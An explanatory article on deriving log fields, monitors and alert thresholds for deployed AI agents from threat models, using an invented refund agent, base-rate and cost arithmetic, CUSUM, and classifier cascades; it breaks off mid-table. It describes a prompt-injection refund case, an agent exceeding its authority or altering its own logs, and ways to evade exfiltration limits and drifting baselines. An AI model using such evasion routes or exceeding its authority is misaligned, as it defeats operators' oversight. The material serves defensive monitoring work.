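# Using threat models to choose logging, monitoring and alert thresholds for deployed AI systems

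## From a threat to a log entry, a monitor and an alert

Threat modelling means working out in advance what could go wrong with a system, who or what would cause it, and by what steps. Security teams developed it for conventional software, where the same input gives the same output. Companies that run AI systems also use it, including after release, when it helps them decide which events to record, which behaviour to monitor, and how far a measurement must move before the system alerts someone.

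Every operator has to make these decisions, because none can store everything or read everything it stores. For example, an invented online shop puts a customer-service agent on its website. An AI agent is a large language model (software that produces text in reply to text) with tools that let it act as well as answer. This one handles 20,000 conversations a day. It can look up orders and delivery records, and it can refund up to $100 on its own. A member of staff must approve larger refunds.

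### The terms

A threat model is a written account of what needs protection, what could harm it, by what steps, and with what consequences. In Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling*, a "threat" is an action that can cause harm, though some security specialists use the word for the person behind the action. The *cyber threat* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is broader and includes any "circumstance or event" that could do damage through an information system. The broad sense suits AI better, because the refund agent can lose the shop money without an attacker being involved. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* covers attacks and also accidents, in which users overrate the system, use its answers outside their intended context, or accept errors they cannot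 easily spot.

An event is one occurrence that a system can record. For the shop, events include a customer's message, a refund, a refusal, and a change to the agent's instructions. A log is the stored record of events. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023) describes a log as made up of entries, one per event. Each entry has fields such as the time, the account and the amount.

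A monitor is anything that examines events for signs of a threat, whether a fixed rule, a statistic, a trained classifier, a second AI model, or a person reading a sample. An alert is a notice that prompts a person or an automatic process to act, and the alert threshold is the score, count or rate at which the monitor sends one. Scarfone and Mell's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007) gives the example of a set number of failed connection attempts in 60 seconds. The guide covers software that detects break-ins on computer networks. It is old, and NIST drafted a revision in 2012 but later retired the draft unfinished, though the guide's vocabulary has dated less than its examples.

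### Why testing before release is not enough

The shop's engineers test the system before release on inputs they chose, with right answers they know, and they can run a failed case again. Once the system is released, the inputs come from customers, nobody has marked the answers, and a wrong refund costs the shop money.

The clearest reason to monitor a deployed system is that some faults are too rare to show up reliably in testing. Suppose the agent misreads the refund policy once in every 10,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 conversations has roughly a one-in-ten chance of showing the fault, but the live agent will make the mistake about twice a day. Other threats arise only after the system has been running for a while, so no test set contains them. For example, a customer might spend six weeks learning where the agent's limits are, or someone might edit a policy document in the fourth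 month.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority draws the same division in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It recommends testing accuracy, policy adherence and tool use before deployment, then rolling the agent out gradually with continuous monitoring, on the grounds that nobody can anticipate every risk of an agent that interacts with a changing environment. *Singapore issues governance and security guidance for agentic AI*, a post on the law blog Inside Privacy, reports that the framework also covers what to log and where alert thresholds might be set. NIST (2026) still lists as open questions how often to monitor and whether the effort should match the level of risk.

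The two activities overlap when a team tests its monitoring before release. In an article on observability (the ability to tell from outside what a system is doing), Microsoft advises teams to check before launch that the runtime protections detect staged attacks and that the logs let an investigator reconstruct them. Microsoft suggests that a system that fails these checks may not be ready for production.

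### The chain, link by link

Turning a threat into a useful alert involves specifying eight things in order: what to protect, what could cause harm, the steps that lead to harm, the trace each step leaves, the log field that records the trace, the monitor that reads the field, the alert threshold, and the response.

Microsoft recommends that teams identify what they are protecting before they consider attacks. The shop would first list its money and its customers' data. It should also list correct decisions, including refunds for the customers who deserve them. Microsoft warns that teams tend to under-protect abstract assets such as trust and correctness, where failures do the most lasting damage. The same exercise should produce a short list of things the agent must never do. Here, it must never refund more than the customer paid or send the money to a different card.

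A dishonest customer wants a refund for a $92 parcel that arrived. He attaches an invoice with a line in tiny, pale type telling the support agent that the carrier has confirmed the loss and that a full refund is due. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the customer's text in one stream, so it may treat the line as an instruction. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The agent skips the delivery lookup and calls the refund tool with the reason "lost in transit". The refund goes through because $92 is under the $100 limit.

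Every step left a trace: a strange sentence in the attachment, a missing lookup, and a refund reason that contradicts the carrier's record. But nothing crashed, and the usual health measures of a web service (uptime, speed, error counts) look fine. Microsoft describes a similar case in which the dashboards show no problem while one agent fetches a web page containing hidden instructions and passes the text to a second agent, which forwards confidential documents to outsiders.

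To capture these traces, the shop needs to log several fields: the attachment's text as the model received it, a label for the source of each piece of text, the tools the agent called and in what order, the details of each call, the permissions in force, and the delivery status at that moment. Most of these are on Microsoft's list of what to capture. Microsoft also advises using a stable identifier to link all the turns of a conversation, and linking events over the same span as the system's memory. Read narrowly, that rule gives too short a span for the shop's threat. The customer remembers what worked after the chat window closes, even though the agent may retain nothing, so the log needs an identifier that follows the account from one conversation to the next.

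With those fields in place, the monitor can be a simple rule that compares the refund reason with the delivery status. The threshold is a single mismatch, and the response is to hold the payment until a person has looked at it.

Microsoft proposes that impact should decide a failure's priority and likelihood should decide the form of the response, so that rare, severe failures go to people and frequent ones get automatic controls. It rejects the older practice of multiplying impact by likelihood, because a one-in-a-million behaviour may occur thousands of times a day in a global product. The problem in that example seems to be more the measure of likelihood than the multiplication, since a team that used expected cases per day instead of the chance per conversation would not have dismissed the risk. The advice still holds, because a team often has no reliable estimate of likelihood to multiply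 by.

The same chain gives a different row for each of the shop's threats. The numbers are invented, and sensible ones would depend on how rare abusive claims are compared with honest ones.

| Threat | Trace | Log fields | Monitor | Alert | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a customer's message | Text addressed to the agent; refund reason contradicts delivery record | Full message and attachment text; source of each passage; refund details; delivery status at the time | Rule comparing reason with status; classifier that looks for instructions in customer text | One mismatch, or a classifier score above 0.9 | Hold the payment; staff review within an hour |
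| User testing limits over weeks | Many small claims; refusals followed by reworded requests | Account and card identifiers; wording of each claim; outcome, including refusals; time | Count per customer across all conversations | More than five claims in 60 days, or three refusals later reversed | Send the account's claims to staff; search its earlier conversations |
| Slowly worsening answers | Repeat contacts about the same problem; more corrections by staff; misquoted policy | Answer text; versions of model, instructions and policy document; repeat contacts; marks from a weekly sample | Staff mark a random sample and compare it with the marks at launch | Share of correct answers three points below launch level, two weeks running | Find what changed; restore the earlier version; contact affected customers |
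| Agent exceeding its authority | Refund above $100 with no approval; call to a tool outside its list | Tool name and details; permission in force; approval number and approver; result | Rule inside the payment service | Any single case | Block the payment; suspend the agent's refund permission; call the engineer on duty |

The last row depends on IMDA's distinction between an agent's action-space, meaning what its tools and permissions let it do, and its autonomy, meaning how freely it decides what to do. If the $100 limit is only written in the agent's instructions, the refund tool will still accept $5,000, and the shop is relying on the model to follow the instruction. If the payment service enforces the limit, an attempt to exceed it will fail, and that failed attempt is worth an alert. The monitor also belongs in the payment service, because an agent with write access to its own log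 could alter or destroy the records. Scarfone and Mell advise keeping a second copy of logs on a central server because an intruder who takes over the monitoring software could do the same.

The third row is the hardest to fill in. In the opinion piece *Threat hunters think about AI risk differently*, Joseph McNamara, a threat hunter at US Army Cyber Command, asks what would happen if someone manipulated a hospital AI's inputs so that its answers degraded over time, and how the hospital would notice. He expects the first sign in many organisations to be a subtle oddity in behaviour rather than a failure. No single conversation contains the evidence, so the shop has to pay people to mark a sample every week.

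A different system would need a different table. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 works on attacks and defences for systems that contain language models. It ties the relevant threats to the use case and to design choices, such as where the input comes from and what the model can access. It also notes that resources are limited. A team therefore has to choose monitors for its own system instead of copying someone else's list.

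### What happens when a link is missing

Each step depends on the ones before it. If the shop had not listed fair treatment of honest customers among its assets, it might have logged only refunds. A refusal moves no money and calls no tool, so it would not appear in that log, and the agent could turn away hundreds of people with valid claims even if every monitor worked as designed. If the shop logged the refund reason but not the delivery status, and the carrier overwrote old statuses, the rule that compares the two would be missing the status it needs.

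Later gaps look more like waste. A classifier may score every message for hidden instructions, but if nobody has set a threshold for alerts, the scores go unread. An alert may sit unread in a shared inbox on a Friday evening while the payment settles within minutes. McNamara cites a 2024 survey in which security teams ignored 62% of their alerts. The figure is second-hand, from an opinion article, so it deserves some caution, but it is plausible that tired people with too many alerts stop reading them.

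A missing log usually does more damage than a missing monitor, because an investigator can still use a good log to work out afterwards what happened, while a monitor is useless if the relevant event was never logged. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* offers a simple measure of whether the whole chain works: misuse should come to light mainly through logs and monitoring rather than user complaints.

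### Logging choices are hard to undo

If the shop decides in June that five claims in 60 days is too generous, an engineer can change the number to three that afternoon. She can also run the new rule over the stored claims from January to May to see whom it would have caught. The change will not recover money the shop has already paid out, but it is easy to make and reverse. Scarfone and Mell advise administrators to adjust thresholds periodically as the environment and the threats change.

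Suppose she finds in June that the log never recorded which card received each refund. She can add the field from that day on, but nobody can search the earlier months of the log for refunds from several accounts going to one card. Sometimes another system has the missing data, and the payment processor probably kept its own card records. But if the shop stored only the customer's typed message, no other system kept the pale line of text in the invoice. Deleting records has the same effect as never making them, so a shop that discards conversations after 30 days cannot investigate a 60-day pattern, whatever its alert threshold.

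This is why Microsoft tells teams to build logging in at design time. It is also a reason to record more than today's monitors read, within limits. Stored conversations contain names, addresses and complaints about medical products, and once a thief has copied them, the exposure can't be undone. Microsoft therefore asks teams to weigh forensic needs against privacy, retention rules and the law, and lists processing delay and the labour of review among the drawbacks of its approach. Little settled guidance exists on how to balance these concerns. When Scarfone and Souppaya published their draft guide in 2023, they asked reviewers whether it should help organisations set retention periods and decide which kinds of logging serve a purpose.

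### Looking for named threats, or for anything unusual

Monitoring takes two broad forms. Named-threat detection looks for signs of a harm described in advance, while anomaly detection flags departures from a baseline, a record of what is normal.

The classic way to detect a named threat is with a signature, a pattern that corresponds to a known attack. Scarfone and Mell judge signatures very effective against known threats but largely ineffective against unknown threats, disguised threats, and many variants of known threats. In their example, a rule that looks for a malicious attachment named "freepics.exe" misses it once the attacker renames it "freepics2.exe". They add that signature matching checks each event separately, so it misses an attack whose individual steps all look innocent.

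That last weakness comes more from the technique used in 2007 than from the approach itself. The shop's count of claims per customer is designed for a threat named in advance, and it covers 60 days. A modern classifier may also recognise a reworded injection that no fixed string would match. Somebody still has to think of the threat first, which is a more serious limitation. But an alert for a named threat is easy to act on, because whoever wrote the rule knew what it was for and could write the response beside it.

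Anomaly detection can catch problems that nobody anticipated. The software builds a profile of typical activity over a training period of days or weeks, then compares new activity with it. Microsoft recommends such baselines for agents, covering how often they call tools, how much they retrieve, how much text they process and how their quality scores are distributed. If the shop's agent issued four times its usual number of refunds at three in the morning, this kind of monitor would flag it even if nobody had anticipated the cause.

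Scarfone and Mell report that anomaly-based products often produce many false alarms, because harmless activity can be unusual too. They give the example of a monthly maintenance job that never ran during the training period. For the shop, a similar example would be the surge in returns after Christmas. Analysts also find it hard to tell why a given alert fired, which slows the response. And if abuse was already under way during the training period, the profile includes it as normal.

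Gradual abuse is especially hard to detect. A fixed baseline becomes outdated as the business changes, so many systems update theirs continually, but this lets an attacker evade detection by increasing their activity gradually. Suppose the shop compares each week's refunds with the previous week's and alerts at a 20% rise. If abuse raises refunds by 2% a week, it never triggers the alert, and after a year refunds are about 2.8 times their starting level. A baseline fixed at launch would trigger the alert in the tenth week, but it would also do so if refunds rose 2% a week only because sales did.

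Anomaly detection also depends on the threat model, because someone must choose which quantities to measure. A monitor that profiles refund totals will not flag a month in which the agent refunds the wrong people at its usual rate and for the usual amounts.

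## How an alert threshold is calculated

The alert thresholds in the refund agent's table, such as five claims in 60 days, were invented. An operator can calculate them instead. Depending on the threat, the calculation starts from the cost of reviewing an alert, the time the operator needs to stop the harm, or the normal day-to-day variation in a measurement.

### Why most alerts about a rare harm are false

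The base rate is the share of all events that involve the harm. Recall is the share of those events that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. A vendor can measure recall and the false positive rate on test data before selling the monitor. Precision depends on those two rates and on the base rate, so the same monitor will have different precision for customers with different base rates.

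If a chat service has 10 million conversations a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, it has 100 harmful conversations a day. A monitor with 90% recall flags 90 of them. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 10,000 of the other 9,999,900 conversations. The service gets about 10,090 alerts a day, of which 90 are real, so the monitor's precision is about 0.9%.

With *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate, the general formula is:

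precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

This is Bayes' theorem, which converts the chance of an alert given harm into the chance of harm given an alert. Axelsson applied it to network intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small network that writes a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions that leave ten records each, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. With perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of the alarms are real. If recall drops to 70%, that share falls only to 58%. But if the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the share falls to 2% even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such a system more than missed intrusions do. He assumed his traffic figures instead of measuring them, but his conclusion depends only on intrusions being rare.

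For the chat service, too, raising recall from 90% to 100% lifts precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%, while cutting the false positive rate tenfold lifts it to 8.3%.

Reading 10,090 alerts at five minutes each takes 841 hours. If a reviewer can read attentively for six hours a shift, the service needs 140 reviewers every day, and each will find a real case about once every day and a half. Five minutes may be too short. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients. A reviewer there has to judge whether an agent's decision was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of banking as well as skill at sorting alerts.

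People also stop believing an alarm that is usually wrong, a problem known as alert fatigue. Axelsson found no experiments on it in network security, so he drew on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. As he read them, most operators would have stopped trusting the device by the time half its alarms were false. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a figure that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout, though false alarms are not its only cause. Attackers can exploit this distrust of alarms. Axelsson repeats old security lore that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

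### Adding a second check

The usual remedy is to run a slower, more accurate check on whatever the first monitor flags. Suppose this check keeps 90% of the real cases and removes 99% of the false ones. That leaves 81 of the 90 real cases and 100 false ones. Precision rises to about 45%, and the 181 alerts take 15 hours to read, which is work for three people instead of 140. But the service now misses 19 of the 100 harmful conversations instead of 10.

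The second check may remove fewer than 99% of the false alerts, because it sees only conversations that the monitor has already flagged, such as a toxicology student's questions about poisons. If the monitor and the second check are both language models trained on similar examples, they will tend to make the same mistakes. If the second check removes only 90% of the false alerts, 1,000 remain, precision is 7.5%, and the reading takes 90 hours. An operator needs to test the second check on the monitor's own alerts, because a test on ordinary traffic will overstate its accuracy.

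*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes several cascades of this kind that Anthropic developed to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one version, a small model screens every exchange and passes about 10% of the traffic to a model roughly three times as large. The small model can flag that much because a flag only sends the exchange to the larger model, and the user notices nothing. The small model still accounts for about 77% of the computation because it reads every exchange.

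The team based the large model's threshold on a tolerable rate of flags and the small model's on recall, the share of attacks caught. For the large model, whose flags lead to refusals, they picked the score at which, working alone, it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. For the small model, whose flags only use some computing time, they picked a score low enough to catch the vast majority of attacks that their own testers had written.

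A later version replaced the small model with a probe, a classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity and uses very little compute. In a trial on production traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. On 10 million exchanges a day, that would mean 5,000 flags instead of 38,000. A low flag rate doesn't show that a monitor catches attacks, so the team also had people attack the system for more than 1,700 hours. None of them found a single method that drew highly detailed answers to all eight target questions.

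*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the same arrangement for Google's models, in which a probe is followed by a costlier language model and each has its own threshold. The savings are large enough to change what an operator can afford. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers once added 23% to the cost of computing, and that the cascade cut that to about 1%.

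### When a false alarm is worth its cost

Whether 0.9% is a bad precision depends on the harm. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle: given the probability of each possibility, choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost. For an alert, let *p* be the probability that the event is harmful, *c* the cost of reviewing it, and *L* the loss that acting on the alert would avert. If nobody looks, the expected avoidable loss is *p* × *L*. If somebody looks, the cost is *c*. The operator should therefore alert when:

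p > c ÷ L

*L* includes only the loss that acting on the alert would prevent. For a refund that has already settled, *L* is close to zero, so a review is not justified, however high the probability.

Suppose a five-minute review costs $5. For a $100 refund that the shop can still stop, the threshold is 5%. If acting would save $10,000, the threshold is 0.05%, so the operator should accept up to 1,999 false alarms for each real case. At $1 million, the operator should accept almost 200,000. The chat service's 10,090 alerts cost about $560 for each real case found, which is too much to protect a $100 refund but worth paying if each case would otherwise cost $10,000. If the threshold, *c* ÷ *L*, is below the base rate, the operator should review every conversation under this rule. In practice, that is a reason to redesign or withdraw the feature.

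The rule requires a true probability of harm, and a classifier's score usually isn't one. Suppose the engineers trained the classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages. Even if it is perfectly calibrated on that mixture, the refund table's score of 0.9 means that a message is nine times as likely to be harmful as harmless only within that mixture. In live traffic, where harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 99,999 to 1, a message with the same score has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of being harmful, which is less than 1/500 of the 5% threshold.

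When software blocks payments without review, the only cost comes from wrong blocks, which annoy honest customers. If *F* is the cost of a wrong block and *L* is the loss from a fraudulent payment, blocking is better than doing nothing when the probability of fraud, *p*, exceeds *F* ÷ (*F* + *L*). If *F* is $20 and *L* is $100, the threshold is about 17%.

The shop can do nothing, send the case to a reviewer for $5, or block the payment at once, and it should pick the option with the lowest expected cost. Below 5%, it should do nothing, and between 5% and 75%, it should use the reviewer. Above 75%, it should block the payment, because the expected cost of a wrong block is less than the $5 review. This assumes that the reviewer is always right and always in time, and a realistic allowance for mistakes would narrow the middle band. The calculation still produces severity tiers, which are classes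 of alert that each have their own response, from costs that the shop can at least debate.

### When there are more alerts than reviewers

Most teams have a fixed number of reviewers, although the cost rule assumes the operator can always add more. Three reviewers working six hours each can read 216 alerts a day at five minutes per alert. If they take the chat service's 10,090 alerts in order of arrival, they will find about two of the 90 real cases. If the second check filters the queue first, they can read all 181 remaining alerts, which include 81 real cases. A team with a fixed staff may therefore gain far more from better sorting than from a more sensitive monitor.

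When review time is limited, the operator should rank alerts by expected loss averted per minute of review and work down the list until the day ends. An alert with a 2% chance of a $50,000 loss that takes five minutes to check is worth $200 a minute. It ranks above an alert with a 5% chance of a $200,000 loss that takes two hours to check, which is worth $83 a minute, even though the second alert has ten times the expected loss. An alert with a 60% chance of a $500 loss that takes five minutes to check ranks last, at $60 a minute, even though it is the most likely to be real.

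The true cost of a review is then the value of the next alert the reviewer has to skip. If that alert is worth $40, the shop should use $40 in the rule instead of the $5 wage, which raises the threshold for a $100 refund from 5% to 40%.

Lowering a threshold can reduce the number of real cases that people find, if the extra false alerts tire reviewers and make them miss more. Suppose reviewers recognise 95% of real cases when nearly half of the alerts are real, but only 60% when fewer than one in a hundred is. These percentages are invented, but the direction is plausible. Even with enough staff to read all 10,090 alerts, reviewers would catch 54 real cases. With the second check in place they would catch 77, even though that check discards nine real cases.

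A cheaper option is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same problem, that acting on every signal is costly and ignoring signals makes the detector useless, and proposes policies that set a waiting time before the operator responds. One flag raises the chat service's probability of harm from 0.001% to 0.9%. A second flag on the same user would raise it to 89%, provided that a harmful user stays harmful and the two flags are independent. Flags often aren't independent, because a toxicology student will trip the same classifier twice for the same innocent reason. Waiting also lets the harm continue, so it works better against an abuser who makes many small claims than against one who needs a single answer.

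Sampling also saves reading time. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend matching the amount of monitoring to the risk of each deployment, so that an agent that checks loan applications gets more than one that summarises meetings. They point out that network engineers had to resort to sampling, for example by recording one packet in 1,000. Sampling works for estimating an average but is poor at finding rare harm, since a sample of one conversation in 1,000 would include one of the chat service's 100 daily cases about every ten days.

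### Working backwards from the harm and the response time

Some harms require a known amount of money, records or data to complete. For these, the operator can calculate the threshold by dividing that amount by the time it needs to respond, without knowing the base rate.

The calculation is clearest for model theft. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte, or a million megabytes, and the security team wants 30 days to notice and shut out an intruder. Dividing a million megabytes by the 2,592,000 seconds in 30 days gives 0.386 megabytes a second, or about 33 gigabytes a day. If outbound traffic stays below that rate, copying the whole model takes more than 30 days.

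A limit like this depends on several assumptions that the threat model should state. If the building has ten network exits, each with its own limit, the thief needs three days. If he first rounds off the numbers so that the file shrinks to a quarter of its size, he needs about a week. The limit doesn't apply to a stolen hard drive, because the data never passes through the network. Legitimate traffic may also exceed the limit. If each of 10 million daily conversations sends out five kilobytes of text, the answers alone come to 50 gigabytes a day. The operator would then need to send answers through a separate, inspected channel and apply the limit to everything else.

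Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes controls of this kind among the safeguards that the company switched on with its model Claude Opus 4. They limit how fast data can leave the computing environments where weights are stored. Because the weights are large, a thief needs either a long time or a conspicuous amount of bandwidth, and security systems can block traffic that looks unusual. The report gives no numeric limit, and it calls the controls "preliminary" and more experimental than the rest of its selected measures. Anthropic expected rates to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed, so in May 2025 it was not claiming to have reached the position in the example.

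According to the report, setting limits also improved detection in general, because it forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems. The report says the security standard is meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not nation-state attackers or sophisticated insiders. This scope affects the calculation because 30 days is a long time for a criminal gang to stay hidden, but perhaps not for an intelligence service.

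A thief can also avoid a rate-based alert by copying at half the permitted speed, which takes 60 days. To detect this, the operator has to add up the small amounts copied over time.

### Adding up small deviations

Suppose software grades a random sample of 4,900 conversations a day, and 2.0% of them normally contain a failure. Chance alone makes the daily figure vary, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.2 percentage points. The traditional alert threshold is three standard deviations above the average, which here is 2.6%. If the system's quality slips and the true failure rate rises to 2.2%, the daily figure will still be well below the threshold on most days.

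The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of deviations instead of judging each day separately. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954 for industrial inspection. For an upward shift, the formula is:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + yₜ − k)

Here *yₜ* is today's deviation from the baseline, measured in standard deviations, and *Cₜ₋₁* is yesterday's total. The allowance *k* is subtracted every day so that ordinary variation doesn't add up. Engineers usually set it to half the size of the shift they want to detect. The "max" keeps the total from going below zero, so a month of below-baseline values can't hide a later rise. The monitor alerts when the total exceeds a limit, *h*. A second total, with the signs reversed, detects downward shifts.

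In the following invented run, *k* is 0.5 and *h* is 5.

| Day | Failure rate | Deviation (y) | y − k | Running total (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.4% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.9% | −0.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.4% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 2.3% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 2.2% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 2.4% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 6.0: alert |

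The daily failure rate never came near 2.6%, but the total passed 5 on the eighth day. The total also gives an estimate of the new failure rate, which here is 2.25%.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an open statistics textbook, compares the two methods by the average number of observations before an alert:

| True shift, in standard deviations | Fixed limit at three standard deviations | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
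|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM takes about 10 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while the fixed limit takes about 44, and CUSUM also raises slightly fewer false alarms. The fixed limit is faster for large shifts, so engineers often run both. The chapter also describes a refinement that would suit an AI team that has just rolled back a faulty model and wants to know quickly if the repair didn't work. Restarting the total at half of *h* instead of zero cuts the average time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 observations to 6.4, while the average time between false alarms only drops from 465 to 430.

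Teams rarely track only one measure. If a team tracks 50 independent measures, each with its own CUSUM that gives one false alarm in 465 days, it would get a false alarm about every nine days. Whoever sets *h* should therefore start with the number of false alarms the whole team can handle.

### What breaks the arithmetic

The averages in the table assume that observations are independent, that deviations are normally distributed, and that the operator knows the true baseline and standard deviation. Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that interactions with a deployed language model form a dependent process. Users adapt to earlier answers, the documents the model searches change, tools feed their results into later prompts, and the company updates the model. The article is a position piece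 without experiments, but these mechanisms are familiar to operators of such systems.

Dependence usually causes more false alarms. If bad days tend to follow bad days, the running total can climb to 5 without any lasting change. When half of each day's deviation carries over into the next, the variance of a running total over many days triples. Dependence within a day has a similar effect. If one customer's script sends 500 near-identical prompts, the sample of 4,900 contains much less information than its size suggests, and the real standard deviation is larger than 0.2 points.

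It is more practical for operators to set *h* from their own history than from a textbook table. They can remove known patterns, such as a difference between weekdays and weekends, and replay several months of records from a period they believe was healthy. They then pick the *h* that would have produced a tolerable number of alerts. Xie suggests a more thorough approach that looks for a change in how each score depends on the scores before it.

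Operators have also used CUSUM on measures other than failure rates. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of methods for detecting decline in medical AI, describes a study that used it on two sets of COVID-19 audio data. The study calculated a statistic over a sliding window to measure how far recent data differed from earlier data, and added up the values. This method is useful before the correct answers are known because it needs only the inputs. But if the windows overlap, neighbouring values share data, so they aren't independent.

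### Baselines that move

CUSUM also fails if the baseline moves with the decline, as it did in the shop's week-by-week comparison of refunds. Suppose a monitor compares each day with the mean of the previous 30 days, and the failure rate starts at 2.0% and rises by 0.005 percentage points a day. The previous 30 days are on average 15.5 days back, so today's rate is only about 0.08 points above their mean (15.5 × 0.005 = 0.0775). The gap is still 0.08 points after 200 days, when the failure rate has reached 3.0%.

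With a standard deviation of 0.2 points, a three-standard-deviation limit around that moving mean would raise roughly one alert in 200 days. Chance alone would raise one every 300 to 400 days, so an analyst would have little reason to take the alert seriously. A longer window, such as 90 days, helps somewhat because it leaves a gap of 0.23 points, but the mean then takes longer to adjust to harmless changes.

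The same climb is easy to detect when the baseline is fixed at 2.0%. Even without random variation, the running total passes 5 on day 40, when the failure rate is 2.2%. The plain limit of 2.6% takes longer to trigger, but by day 60 it is more likely than not that random variation will have pushed a reading above it.

A permanently fixed baseline can also be inadequate. Xie cites work on multi-agent systems where this may happen because the agents learn and their inputs adapt. A reasonable compromise is to use a moving baseline to detect sudden jumps, alongside a fixed one that changes only when a named person decides that the new level is acceptable and records why. The team can then see when many small resets, each reasonable on its own, add up to a large change.

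### The inputs nobody knows

In the chat service example, the base rate and recall were given. A real operator knows how many alerts it gets and, after review, how many were correct, but not how many harmful conversations the monitor missed. It therefore can't work out the base rate or recall from the alerts alone. Ninety confirmed cases a day might mean 100 harmful conversations and a recall of 90%, or 900 harmful conversations and a recall of 10%.

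An error in the base rate estimate affects the rest of the calculation. If the true base rate is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 100,000, the chat service's precision after both checks is 7.5% instead of 45%.

Planted test cases give an estimate of recall. The operator writes harmful conversations, feeds them through the live monitor without telling the reviewers, and counts how many are confirmed. If the process catches 180 of 200, recall on those cases is 90%, with a margin of about four points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether the planted cases resemble real ones, since a test writer tends to think of the same attacks as the person who built the monitor. Anthropic's report describes a partial remedy, a bug bounty that pays outsiders for new ways past its classifiers. Real attackers may still do things that no tester thought of, so recall on planted cases is probably optimistic.

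Reviewing a random sample can estimate the base rate when the problem is common. If 2% of answers contain an error, a reviewer who reads 1,000 of them will find about 20. Random review is nearly useless for rare harm. A reviewer who reads 1,000 random conversations and finds no harm can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the base rate is below about 0.3%, which is 300 times the true figure in the example. Checking for missed cases is even harder. The chat service misses 10 harmful conversations among the nearly 10 million it didn't flag, so to find one, a reviewer would have to read about a million unflagged conversations, which would take about 83,000 hours.

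Reading the conversations that scored just under the threshold is far more productive. If reviewers find five real cases there on a day when the monitor caught 90, recall is at most 90 out of 95, or about 95%, which helps the operator decide where to set the threshold. Anthropic also runs slower monitors over stored traffic. These have more computing time than the classifiers that run during the conversation, so they can be used to estimate how often those classifiers miss an attack or block something harmless. The estimates leave out any attack that the slower monitors also miss.

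The response time is easier to measure. An operator can stage an alert at two in the morning on a Sunday and time how long someone takes to act.

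## A list of fourteen threats turned into logging requirements

The refund agent's log fields came from four threats to one invented shop. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to cover any application built on a language model. It lists fourteen categories of threat and the evidence that an application should record for each. It is a position paper, written at two universities in Singapore, and its list follows a forthcoming Singaporean technical reference on the security of such applications.

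### Eight stages of an application

The paper divides the handling of a request into eight stages. A user sends a prompt (stage 1). The client, the software that coordinates the application, asks what tools are available (stage 2) and sends the model a prompt that combines the user's words with that information (stage 3). The model may then consult stored documents or its own long-term memory (stage 3*). It replies with a plan for using tools (stage 4). The client runs the tools and collects the results (stage 5), assembles a final prompt (stage 6), gets the final answer (stage 7) and delivers it to the user (stage 8). An agent may loop through stages 3 to 5 many times before it answers.

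For each threat category, the paper lists the routes an attack or failure can take, the stages where each route appears, and the evidence available at each stage. It then combines this evidence into one audit log for the category. For example, an instruction hidden in a stored document enters at stage 3*, so the log needs the document's identifier, source and text from that stage. An engineer can also tell from the stage which component has to write the entry. The chat window can't write this one because it receives only what the user typed, not the document.

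The fourteen categories include attacks such as prompt injection and copying the model through its interface, leaks of private data, and problems that need no attacker, such as drift and misinformation. The list excludes attacks during training and ordinary software flaws. Prompt injection, gradual manipulation, drift and misuse cover most of the threats to the refund agent. The tables below add innocent events for these four categories because the paper rarely gives any.

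### Prompt injection

An injected instruction can arrive in the user's message, in a retrieved document or in a tool's output. In one of the paper's examples, an email search returns a message that tells the agent to delete a folder.

| Recorded | What it could reveal | Innocent event that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
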